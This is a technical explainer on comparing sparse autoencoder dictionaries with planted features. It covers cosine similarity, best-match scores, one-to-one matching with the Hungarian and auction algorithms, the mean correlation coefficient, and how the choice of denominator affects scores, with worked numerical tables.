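# One-to-one matching and permutation-invariant distances for scoring learned dictionaries

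## Why two dictionaries cannot be compared entry by entry

Dictionary learning is the task of finding, from data alone, a set of directions such that every data point is roughly a weighted sum of a few of them. A data point is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a small image patch or the activity of each neuron in one layer of a neural network. A direction is a list of the same size, scaled so that its length as a vector is 1. The dictionary is the matrix whose columns are the directions. A data point's codes are its weights on all the directions, and they are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero. For example, a dictionary might hold thousands of directions while each data point has nonzero weights on only five.

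Researchers in neuroscience and signal processing have worked on the problem since the 1990s. Much of the recent interest comes from people who study language models, because single neurons in these models are hard to read: one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe a hypothesis that would explain this, called superposition. The network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations rather than its own neuron. (A feature, in this usage, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French.)

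*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that when at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to read out every feature with a linear map. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions is called overcomplete, and its directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some of them overlap.

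### Encoder and decoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that does dictionary learning on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns a data point x into codes:

f = σ(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, that is, one hidden unit of the autoencoder. Usually σ involves the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero; a popular variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries. The decoder then rebuilds the data point from the codes:

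x̂ = Af + c

A is the dictionary, and its columns are the directions of the latents. c is a constant offset. Training adjusts W, b, A and c so that x̂ comes close to x while f stays sparse. The sparsity comes either from TopK or from a penalty on large codes in the training objective. The objective contains no information about which directions are the right ones.

### Planted features

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) notes that language models have no ground-truth dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic data for this reason, as the only setting where an autoencoder's true quality can be computed.

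To test an autoencoder against known features, the experimenter first picks a set of directions, called planted features, and makes data from sparse sums of them. The experimenter then trains the autoencoder on the data alone and compares its decoder with the planted features. An early example for sparse autoencoders is *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report that Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the AI safety company Conjecture published in 2022. It used 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each data point combined about five of them on average, in amounts between 0 and 1, and some features appeared more often than others. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scales the method up to 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, and adds features that tend to occur together and features that can fire only when a "parent"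 feature does.

We can't score a learned dictionary by subtracting its matrix from the planted one and measuring the difference. This fails even when the autoencoder has recovered the planted dictionary perfectly.

### Order and scale

In this example, the two planted features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a data point is made from two parts of the first and one part of the second. The table shows three dictionaries that all rebuild this data point exactly.

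| Dictionary | Column 1 | Column 2 | Codes | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planted | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 and 1 | (2.6, 0.8) |
| Columns swapped | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 1 and 2 | (2.6, 0.8) |
| Swapped and rescaled | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 and 4 | (2.6, 0.8) |

Swapping the columns changes nothing as long as the codes are swapped too, and this holds for every data point. An autoencoder can make the swap by exchanging two rows of W and two entries of b, and the order its latents end up in depends on the random initialization. Yet subtracting the swapped dictionary from the planted one leaves entries of 0.4, −0.4, −0.8 and 0.8. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1.26, compared with 1.41 for the planted dictionary itself. By this measure, the perfect dictionary has a relative error of nearly 90%, only slightly better than the 100% error of a matrix of zeros.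 Trying every order is infeasible for dictionaries of realistic size, because the number of ways to order 512 columns has 1,167 digits.

Similarly, doubling a column and halving its code leaves the product unchanged, and a ReLU encoder can halve the code by halving the latent's row of W and its offset. Sharkey and colleagues fixed every column at length 1, which also prevents the autoencoder from lowering a penalty on code size by growing its columns and shrinking its codes without changing its output.

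Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, put both freedoms into one definition. Two dictionaries A and A′ are equivalent if

A′ = A P D

where P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the columns, and D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which rescales them. The codes change to f′ = D⁻¹Pᵀf, and the two changes cancel, so that A′f′ = Af. In the last row of the table, P swaps the two columns and D has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal.

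The definition allows only reordering and rescaling because the codes must be sparse. Reconstruction alone would allow far more, since any two directions in the plane that are not parallel can rebuild every point exactly. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because a point such as (2, 0) needs one planted feature but both columns of almost any other dictionary. Song and colleagues rely on a theorem by Hillar and Sommer that makes this precise and also covers overcomplete dictionaries. Suppose two dictionaries each give different results for different codes with at most k non-zero entries, and both rebuild a rich enough set of data points from such codes without error. Then they can differ only by a reordering P and a rescaling D. Real autoencoders leave some error, so the theorem describes an ideal case, but it still shows which differences a fair comparison has to ignore.

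Scale is the easy part to ignore. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite ways. Stretching either vector makes no difference. The measure covers directions only and carries no information about when a latent fires. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, even when both autoencoders reconstruct their data perfectly.

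### Sign

The diagonal of D may also hold negative numbers, and whether it should depends on the method.

Independent component analysis, an older relative of dictionary learning, aims to recover statistically independent signals from mixtures of them, such as two voices from two microphone recordings. Multiplying both a voice and its column of the mixing matrix by −1 leaves the recordings unchanged. The flipped voice is also as good an answer as the original, so the flip is a symmetry of the problem. Classical sparse coding has the same symmetry. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that its codes can be positive or negative, so one dictionary vector can represent both its own direction and the opposite one.

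An autoencoder whose codes are never negative does not have this symmetry. Suppose the planted feature is (1, 0), the data point is (2, 0), and the latent has learned (−1, 0). To rebuild the point, the latent would need a code of −2. The best allowed code is 0, which leaves the whole point unexplained. As Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) describe in *AbsTopK*, a standard autoencoder therefore needs two latents pointing in opposite directions to represent a concept that runs both ways, such as male versus female.

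Many scores still use the absolute value of the cosine, under which (1, 0) and (−1, 0) match perfectly. Song and colleagues take the absolute value because their definition of equivalence includes sign flips. This is reasonable for their planted data, because they draw the codes from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, so a planted direction and its opposite describe the data equally well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also take the absolute value, but this is harder to justify because their planted codes are never negative.

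Using the absolute cosine probably does little harm for features that an autoencoder has recovered well, since a latent pointing exactly backwards would normally not reduce the error, and training would not favor keeping it there. However, if a feature is present most of the time, the constant offset c can include it by default, and a backwards latent can subtract it when it is absent. That latent has an absolute cosine of 1 with the planted feature, even though it fires exactly when the feature is missing.

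Opposite latents are common enough to matter in comparisons between two autoencoders trained on a language model. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Many of these latents came in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. On one text, one latent in such a pair seemed to follow facts about a casino, while the other seemed to follow the search for a buyer. A comparison that uses absolute cosine would treat the two as interchangeable.

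Suvorikova and colleagues keep the sign of the cosine and define the distance between two directions as 2 − 2 cos(u, v), which is 0 for identical directions, 2 for perpendicular ones and 4 for opposite ones. The signed cosine is the safer choice when the planted codes and the activations are both non-negative. The absolute value suits methods whose codes can be negative, including the autoencoder Zhu and colleagues propose, which keeps the codes of largest magnitude regardless of sign.

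### The best-match score

Cosine similarity settles scale, and the choice between signed and absolute values settles sign. Order remains, and the simplest way to deal with it is to compare everything with everything. For each planted feature, find the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity, and average those maxima over the planted features. This is the best-match score, which the literature calls mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. With G planted features t and J learned directions a, it is

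(1/G) × the sum over all t of [the largest cos(t, a) over all a].

Reordering the columns of either dictionary leaves the score unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues used this version in 2022, averaging over the planted features, because it works when G and J differ. Learned directions that are not the best match for any planted feature don't affect the score. For language-model activations, where they had no planted features, they used the smaller of two learned dictionaries instead.

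The average can also run the other way, over the latents:

(1/J) × the sum over all a of [the largest cos(t, a) over all t].

The average over latents and the average over planted features are different quantities. With the earlier planted features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), an autoencoder with a single latent at (1, 0) has an average of 1 over latents but only 0.8 over planted features, because the latent's cosine with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6. If the autoencoder instead has found both features and has a third, useless latent at (0, −1), the average over planted features is 1 and the average over latents is 0.67. (With absolute cosines, the average over latents would be 0.93, because the useless latent's cosine of −0.8 with (0.6, 0.8) would count as 0.8.) Roughly, missing features lower the average over planted features, and stray latents lower the average over latents.

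"MMCS" alone is ambiguous because papers compute it differently. *Group-SAE* (2024) compares autoencoders shared across several layers of a model with ordinary ones trained on single layers. It averages over the ordinary ones and warns that this choice matters for interpretation. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) makes the score symmetric between the two dictionaries and uses absolute cosines. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) still starts from the 256 planted features and counts one as recovered if its best match has a cosine of at least 0.95.

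Both averages allow the same direction to be the best match for any number of others. Suppose one latent points halfway between the two planted features, at about (0.89, 0.45), and the only other is the useless latent at (0, −1). The halfway latent has a cosine of 0.89 with each planted feature, so the average over planted features is a high 0.89, even though the autoencoder has found neither feature. Sharkey and colleagues saw a related weakness in their own score, which doesn't account for redundant copies of a feature, and they expected to look for something better.

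One candidate is the one-to-one score, which pairs planted features with latents, using each direction at most once. It takes more computation than finding the best matches, and it has to pair some directions that are barely similar. What can a researcher learn from it that the best matches don't show?

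## One-to-one matching and the Hungarian algorithm

The best-match score and the one-to-one score both start from a table with a row for each planted feature and a column for each latent. Each entry is the absolute cosine similarity of the two directions, although the method is the same with signed cosines. The best-match score is the average of the row maxima. The one-to-one score uses the set of entries with the largest sum, subject to the rule that each row and each column is used at most once.

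Finding that choice is called the assignment problem. Textbooks usually explain it with workers and jobs. Each worker does one job, each pairing has a cost, and a manager wants the lowest total. The best plan may give some workers a job other than the one they do most cheaply, because giving them that job would raise the cost of the other workers' jobs by more than it saved.

With N planted features and N latents, write C(i, j) for the entry in row i and column j. A permutation σ pairs planted feature i with latent σ(i), and the task is to find the permutation that maximizes

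the sum over all i of C(i, σ(i)).

This pairing also repairs the failed idea of subtracting one dictionary from the other. For two vectors a and b of length 1,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b = 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

If b may change its sign, the closer of b and −b lies at a squared distance of 2 − 2|cos(a, b)| from a. Over N pairs, these distances sum to 2N minus twice the sum of the absolute cosines. Since N is fixed, the pairing with the largest sum of absolute cosines also has the smallest total squared distance. The one-to-one score therefore measures how close the learned columns are to the planted ones after the best reordering and sign flips.

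### Three planted features and three latents

Sobhani, Comon and colleagues (2022), in *CorrIndex*, a paper on scoring methods that separate mixed signals, give a small table that shows how easily a simpler procedure goes wrong. In the terms used here, it reads:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted feature 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Planted feature 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
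| Planted feature 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

With three rows and three columns, there are only six possible pairings, so we can check them all. Their total cosines are 2.40, 1.85, 1.50, 1.50, 1.30 and 1.15. The best pairing matches each planted feature with the latent of the same number. Its total is 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.70 = 2.40, which gives a one-to-one score of 2.40 / 3 = 0.80. Sobhani and colleagues measure error as half the total squared distance, which equals N minus the sum of the cosines. Here it is 3 − 2.40 = 0.60.

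Suppose we instead match each latent to its most similar planted feature. The column maxima are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.70, which total 2.45, for an error of 0.55. But latents 1 and 2 are both matched to planted feature 2, and planted feature 1 is left unmatched. This error can never exceed the exact one, because the procedure searches a larger set of assignments that includes every one-to-one matching. Sobhani and colleagues therefore call it optimistic.

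One repair is to cross out each row once it has been matched to a latent. This greedy method makes the best available choice at each step and never revises it. Going from left to right, it matches latent 1 to planted feature 2 at 0.85. Latent 2 fits that feature better, at 0.90, but the row is already crossed out, and the best remaining entry in latent 2's column is 0.30. Latent 3 is matched to planted feature 3 at 0.70. The total is 1.85 and the error is 1.15, almost twice the exact value. Going from right to left, the same method happens to find the best pairing.

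That dependence on column order is a serious flaw here, because shuffling the columns of a single dictionary could change its score.

A better greedy method takes the largest entry anywhere in the table, crosses out its row and column, and repeats. Its result doesn't depend on the order of the columns, except when entries tie. In the table above it picks 0.90, then 0.80, then 0.70, which is the best pairing. It can still fail, however. Take planted features at angles of 0° and 60° in the plane and latents at 25° and −35°:

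| | Latent at 25° | Latent at −35° |
|---|---|---|
| Planted feature at 0° | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Planted feature at 60° | 0.82 | 0.09 |

The greedy method picks the 0.91 entry and is left with the 0.09 entry, for an average of 0.50. The best pairing uses the two 0.82 entries, for an average of 0.82. In general, the greedy total is at least half the best total, because each greedy pick blocks at most two entries of the best pairing, neither larger than the pick itself.

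The best pairing maximizes a sum, so it doesn't necessarily contain the most good pairs. In this example, if a researcher counts a planted feature as found when its partner has a cosine of at least 0.9, the greedy pairing gives one found feature and the best pairing gives none, because avoiding a terrible match meant losing a close one.

In a larger test, Sobhani and colleagues made 100 directions in 150 dimensions, with a cosine of 0.75 between any two, then shuffled the directions and added heavy noise. They report an error of 0.86 for exact matching, 1.05 for the greedy column-by-column method, and 0.37 for column maxima. They take the gap between 0.37 and 0.86 as evidence that column maxima greatly understate the error.

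However, those two numbers seem to be in different units. The 0.86 is a ratio of lengths and corresponds to an average cosine of 1 − 0.86²/2 = 0.63. One minus 0.63 is 0.37, the error they report for column maxima. The amount of noise they added also implies a cosine of about 0.63 between each direction and its own noisy copy. So the column maxima were probably close to right in this test.

Their result for the greedy method is also odd. They report an error of 0.10 on a shuffled copy with no noise, but in that case every column has a single entry of 1, in the correct row, so the method as they describe it should make no mistakes. The three-by-three table is better evidence against these shortcuts than the simulation.

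### Why a linear program finds a permutation

Checking every pairing works for three features but not for hundreds. One way out is to allow fractional pairings. Let P(i, j) be the share of latent j that goes to planted feature i. The shares can't be negative, and they must add up to 1 in every row and every column. The task is then to choose the shares that maximize

the sum over all i and j of C(i, j) × P(i, j).

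This is a linear program because both the quantity to maximize and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. A possible concern is that the solution will assign half of a latent to one feature and half to another, which would make it useless.

Birkhoff's theorem removes the worry. It states that every table of shares that satisfies the constraints is a weighted average of permutation matrices, that is, of proper one-to-one pairings. For example, suppose latents 1 and 2 in the three-by-three table are each split equally between planted features 1 and 2, while latent 3 goes entirely to planted feature 3. The total is

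0.5 × (0.80 + 0.30 + 0.85 + 0.90) + 0.70 = 2.125.

This is the average of 2.40 and 1.85, the totals of the two proper pairings in the mixture. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so no fractional solution can beat the best proper pairing, and one can equal it only when several pairings tie for best.

Geometrically, the tables of shares form a many-sided solid in a high-dimensional space, and the proper pairings are its corners. A linear function on such a solid always reaches its maximum at a corner.

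### The Hungarian method, step by step

A general solver for linear programs makes no use of the special structure of the assignment problem. Harold Kuhn published a faster method in 1955 and called it Hungarian because he had built it on the work of two Hungarian mathematicians, Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry. (Carl Gustav Jacobi had solved the problem in the 19th century, but hardly anyone noticed until 2006.)

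The method works with costs, so we replace each cosine by 1 minus the cosine. The cost of a pairing is then the error from before, N minus the sum of the cosines. The method relies on the fact that subtracting the same amount from every entry in a column doesn't change the ranking of the pairings. Every pairing uses exactly one entry from each column, so all their costs fall by that amount. The same holds for rows.

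For the three-by-three table, the costs are:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted feature 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Planted feature 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Planted feature 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Start with the columns and subtract the smallest entry of each: 0.15, 0.10 and 0.30. That leaves:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted feature 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
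| Planted feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Planted feature 3 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0 |

The zeros mark each latent's favorite planted feature, and two of them lie in row 2. Row 1 has no zero, so no pairing can consist of zeros only. Now subtract the smallest entry of each row, which is 0.05 in row 1 and 0 in the others:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted feature 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
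| Planted feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Planted feature 3 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0 |

The diagonal entries are now all zero, and they form a valid pairing. Its total error is the sum of the subtractions, 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.60, which is the exact error. No pairing can do better, because no remaining entry is negative and every pairing's total error is therefore at least the 0.60 already subtracted.

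The first three subtractions add up to 0.55, the error we got from column maxima. The last 0.05 comes from the rule that two latents can't match the same planted feature. Latent 1 therefore matches planted feature 1, at 0.80, instead of planted feature 2, at 0.85.

That amount depends on whether we start with the rows or the columns. The row maxima of the original table are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.70, and they lie in three different columns. If it started with the rows, the method would only need to subtract 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30. In this example, the best-match score averaged over planted features therefore equals the one-to-one score, while the average over latents is slightly higher, at 0.82.

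In harder cases, subtracting from rows and columns isn't enough. Suppose these costs remained:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted feature 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted feature 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Planted feature 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Every row and every column has a zero, but planted features 2 and 3 both need latent 1. The method then covers all the zeros with as few lines as possible. Two lines are enough here, one through row 1 and one through column 1. The smallest uncovered entry is 0.2. The method subtracts it from every uncovered entry and adds it to every entry where two lines cross:

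| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Planted feature 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

This step is equivalent to subtracting 0.2 from rows 2 and 3 and adding 0.2 to column 1, so it again keeps the ranking of the pairings. There is now a pairing made of zeros, which matches planted feature 1 with latent 2, planted feature 2 with latent 1, and planted feature 3 with latent 3. A second pairing of zeros is equally good. If there were still none, the method would repeat the step until one appeared.

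### The mean correlation coefficient

Divide the best total by the number of pairs, and the result is what the literature on sparse autoencoders calls the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. Song and colleagues define it for two dictionaries A and B, which may have different widths, as

MCC(A, B) = (1/n) × the largest possible sum over n one-to-one pairs (i, j) of |aᵢ·bⱼ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖),

where n is the smaller of the two widths. When one of the dictionaries holds the planted features, they call the score GT-MCC, for ground truth. When both come from training, they call it PW-MCC, for pairwise.

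The absolute value in this formula can raise the score substantially. The earlier dictionary, with one latent halfway between the planted features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and a useless latent at (0, −1), had a best-match score of 0.89. With signed cosines, its one-to-one score is 0.45, because the halfway latent can be matched to only one feature and the useless latent adds nothing. But its MCC is 0.85, because the useless latent points roughly opposite to (0.6, 0.8) and the absolute value turns their cosine of −0.80 into a similarity of 0.80. The MCC is therefore only slightly below the best-match score, even though one-to-one matching should penalize this dictionary.

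The word "correlation" in the name is left over from an older use in nonlinear independent component analysis, where the independent signals pass through a neural network before anyone observes them. There is no column for each signal, so there are no directions to compare. Researchers instead measure how strongly each recovered signal correlates with each true one over many data points.

Hyvärinen and Morioka reported such mean correlation coefficients for 20 artificial signals in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016). *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) uses the abbreviation MCC and already calls it a standard measure in the field. It computes the correlation of every true signal with every recovered one, then solves the assignment problem on that table. One-to-one pairing predates these papers. Sobhani and colleagues cite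 work by Tichavský and Koldovský, who used the Hungarian method in 2004 to pair separated signals.

In *ICE-BeeM*, Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) used the score in the two ways now common for autoencoders. On artificial data, they compared recovered signals with the true ones. On images, where the true signals are unknown, they trained each model from 20 random initializations and compared the results with each other. They chose the pairing on one half of the test data and computed the correlations on the other half, which is sensible because a search for the best pairing also picks up chance correlations. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that activation-based MCC can be well above zero even for a model that has learned nothing, if many latents could be matched to each true factor.

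Recent autoencoder papers keep the pairing but replace the correlations with cosine similarities between decoder directions. Song and colleagues do this, as do Marks, Paren and colleagues in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), who use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the decoder weights of two autoencoders. Latents can be compared this way because the decoder is linear, so each latent has its own direction.

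The two versions of MCC can give very different scores. Suppose a planted feature is present in four of ten data points, always with a code of 1. A latent's decoder direction matches the feature's exactly, but the latent fires on only one of those four points, also with a code of 1. The cosine similarity is 1.0, while the correlation between the two codes is about 0.41. The decoder version measures whether the direction is right, and the activation version measures whether the latent is active at the right times and by the right amounts. A paper that reports "MCC" without specifying the version therefore omits important information.

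The activation version relies on correlation, which ignores only shifts and changes of scale. Khemakhem and colleagues write that it is unaffected by transformations of individual components, such as squaring, but a signal that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often has a correlation of exactly 0 with its own square. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) points out this problem. Its method first pairs the signals by their ordinary correlations, then trains a small neural network on half of the data to undo the distortion in each pair, and measures the correlation on the other half. This helps with moderate distortions but can't correct a wrong pairing from the first step.

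Researchers can also match an autoencoder's encoder directions, the rows of W. Paulo and Belrose did so in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), and checked which latents had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a feature as shared between two autoencoders only if the two matchings agree and both cosines exceed a threshold. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the two matchings almost surely agree as the autoencoders converge to well-separated features.

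Small errors can't change the best pairing when it is ahead by a clear margin. In the three-by-three table, every entry could move by up to 0.13 in either direction and the same pairing would still be best. When several directions are nearly alike, the margin shrinks, and individual partners may change while the average stays almost the same. The score is therefore more trustworthy than any particular pair.

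### Dictionaries of different widths

Experimenters rarely know how many latents to use, and the number of latents often differs from the number of planted features. Matching is still possible if one adds rows or columns of zeros to make the table square, solves the problem as usual, and ignores pairs that include an added row or column. The average then requires a choice of denominator, which matters more than anything else in this section.

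Take ten planted features at right angles to each other, and suppose any useless latents are at right angles to all of them:

| Learned dictionary | Sum of cosines | Divided by smaller width | Divided by planted features | Divided by latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 latent, correct | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 latents, 1 correct | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 latents, all correct | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
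| 100 latents, 10 correct | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Song and colleagues divide by the smaller width, so a dictionary whose only latent has found one of ten features gets a perfect score. When there are fewer latents than planted features, this choice rewards how accurately the existing latents match planted features. An autoencoder can therefore improve its score by having fewer latents and learning only the easy features.

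Dividing by the number of planted features rewards coverage instead, and the same dictionary gets 0.1. A narrow autoencoder can't score well, however good its latents are. In one experiment, Song and colleagues trained 80 latents on data with 800 planted features and reported a GT-MCC of 0.75, which means that a typical latent is fairly close to some planted feature. Dividing by 800 would give the same pairing a score of 0.075, because at least 720 of the planted features have no latent.

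Once there are at least as many latents as planted features, the two choices agree, and neither penalizes extra latents. The dictionary with 90 useless latents scores 1.0 on both. Only dividing by the number of latents lowers the score for the excess, but this can be unfair, because the experimenter chose the width and the spare latents must still have some direction. Extra latents also give each planted feature more chances to match one by luck, which can raise a wide dictionary's score.

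Work on independent component analysis has mostly dealt with the case where there are more recovered signals than true ones. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) pads the true factors with noise channels until the numbers are equal, then averages over the true factors only. For one of the methods they tested, Hyvärinen and Morioka kept only the 20 components that correlated most strongly with the 20 true signals. Both approaches leave the remaining recovered signals out of the score.

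Dividing by the number of planted features gives the fraction of true directions that an autoencoder has found. Dividing by the smaller width measures something else, and comparing the resulting scores across autoencoders of different widths is risky. Reporting both widths next to the score is safest, since a reader can then convert one version into the other. When two autoencoders have the same width, as in most comparisons between training runs, all three denominators are equal.

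### Computing cost

Both scores need the table of cosines. For two dictionaries with 65,536 directions each, the table has about 4.3 billion entries, or 17 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The best-match score can be computed one block of the table at a time, keeping only the running maxima. Exact matching normally needs access to the whole table, because changing one pair can lead to changes in many others.

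The matching takes even longer. The number of steps in the original Hungarian method grew with the fourth power of the width, and later versions reduced this to the third power. With these versions, doubling the width multiplies the time by about eight. Song and colleagues report that one comparison at 65,536 latents, their largest, took a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor. At 16,384 latents, a comparison should take a few minutes if the time grows with the third power of the width.

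Matching is faster when one dictionary is much narrower than the other, because the time grows with the square of the smaller width times the larger one. Matching 512 planted features to 65,536 latents takes roughly 16,000 times fewer steps than matching 65,536 to 65,536. The exact method is therefore fast enough for most experiments with planted features.

Greedy matching is not always faster than the Hungarian algorithm. In a test by Sobhani and colleagues with 100 directions, the Hungarian algorithm took 4.5 milliseconds and a column-by-column greedy method took 5.3. A general linear programming solver took 1,310 milliseconds to reach the same answer as the Hungarian algorithm. Sobhani and colleagues developed their own index, CorrIndex, partly to avoid matching altogether.

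According to Sobhani and colleagues, approximate methods for very wide dictionaries take time that grows only with the square of the width. One is the auction algorithm, which Khemakhem and colleagues suggest for computing the MCC. It treats the latents as bidders and the planted features as goods, each with a starting price of 0. An unmatched latent bids for the feature for which its cosine minus the price is highest. The bid raises the price by the gap between the latent's two highest values of this difference, plus a small fixed step. The latent then takes the feature, and any latent that held it before has to bid again.

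In the three-by-three table, with a step of 0.01, latent 1 first bids for planted feature 2 and raises its price to 0.06. Latent 2 then bids for the same feature and raises the price to 0.61, because its next-best option is much worse. Planted feature 2 is now worth only 0.85 − 0.61 = 0.24 to latent 1, so latent 1 moves to planted feature 1, which is worth 0.80. Latent 3 takes planted feature 3, and the auction ends with the best pairing.

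In general, the auction's total falls short of the best total by at most the step times the number of pairs, so the average falls short by at most the step. With a step of 0.001, the MCC is at most 0.001 too low, which can change its second decimal only through rounding. The auction is therefore a much safer shortcut than greedy matching, which can lose up to half of the total.

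## Where best-match and one-to-one scores agree and where they part

Finding the best one-to-one pairing takes more computation than finding the best matches, so it is worth doing only when it could change a conclusion. The five small dictionaries below show when it can. Each has as many latents as planted features, so the choice of denominator makes no difference. All cosines are absolute values.

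| Learned dictionary | Best match, averaged over planted features | Best match, averaged over latents | One-to-one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled copy: all planted features, in a new order and with some signs flipped | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Duplicate: four perpendicular features, one found twice and one missed | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| Merger: one latent halfway between two perpendicular features, and one latent perpendicular to both | 0.707 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
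| Rotation: two perpendicular features, with both latents turned by 45° in the same plane | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Crowded pair: one latent halfway between two features that have a cosine of 0.9, and two latents on a third, perpendicular feature | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.658 |

All three scores pass the basic test of the shuffled copy, but only because they use absolute cosines. With signed cosines and two perpendicular features, flipping the sign of one latent would cut both best-match averages to 0.5. The one-to-one score would drop to 0, because the cosines are 1 and −1 under one pairing and both 0 under the other.

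In the duplicate dictionary, every latent points exactly along a planted feature, so the average over latents is 1. The missed feature has a cosine of 0 with every latent, which lowers both the average over features and the one-to-one score to 0.75. Matching adds nothing here, because the two best-match averages together already show what the one-to-one score alone does not, that all the latents are correct but a quarter of the features are missing.

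The average over planted features can rank an autoencoder that merges two features, and so finds neither, above one that finds one feature and misses the other. If the halfway latent moved onto one of the two features, all three scores would be 0.5. With the latent halfway between them, the average over planted features is 0.707, while the one-to-one score and the average over latents are both 0.354. Checking the average over latents is therefore enough to avoid this mistake, without matching.

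No score in the table distinguishes the rotation from other kinds of error. Mixing each of the same two features with an equal amount of noise, in a new direction of its own, produces latents that also score 0.707 three times. Yet if codes can be negative, the rotated latents can rebuild every data point exactly, while the noisy ones can't rebuild any exactly. The full cosine matrix differs between the two cases, with 0.707 in all four cells for the rotation but zeros in two cells for the noisy dictionary. The one-to-one score misses this difference because it uses only one cell per row.

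### The crowded pair

In every row except the last, the one-to-one score equals the lower of the two best-match averages. When the widths are equal, it cannot exceed either average, for the same reason that column maxima cannot overstate the error. A low best-match average therefore implies a low one-to-one score, so matching can reveal a new problem only when both averages are high.

This happens with the crowded pair. Call the two similar features a₁ and a₂ and the third one a₃. The halfway latent has a cosine of √((1 + 0.9)/2) = 0.975 with both a₁ and a₂. The averages are then:

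- over planted features, (0.975 + 0.975 + 1) / 3 = 0.983
- over latents, (0.975 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.992
- one to one, (0.975 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.658

The last sum contains a zero because only one of the two latents on a₃ can be matched with a₃. The other must be matched with a₁ or a₂, and both are perpendicular to it.

Each best-match average misses the same two errors. a₁ and a₂ share a single latent, which matches both features well enough to hide the missing one. More than one latent lies on a₃, and the duplicates go unnoticed because each matches it perfectly. Only one-to-one matching compares the number of latents with the number of features they represent.

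Averaging the two best-match scores doesn't help. CorrIndex, the error measure that Sobhani and colleagues propose, amounts to 1 minus that average, and for this dictionary it is 0.013.

The more similar a₁ and a₂ are, the better the best-match averages look:

| Cosine of a₁ and a₂ | Averaged over planted features | Averaged over latents | One-to-one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.805 | 0.902 | 0.569 |
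| 0.5 | 0.911 | 0.955 | 0.622 |
| 0.9 | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.658 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.666 |

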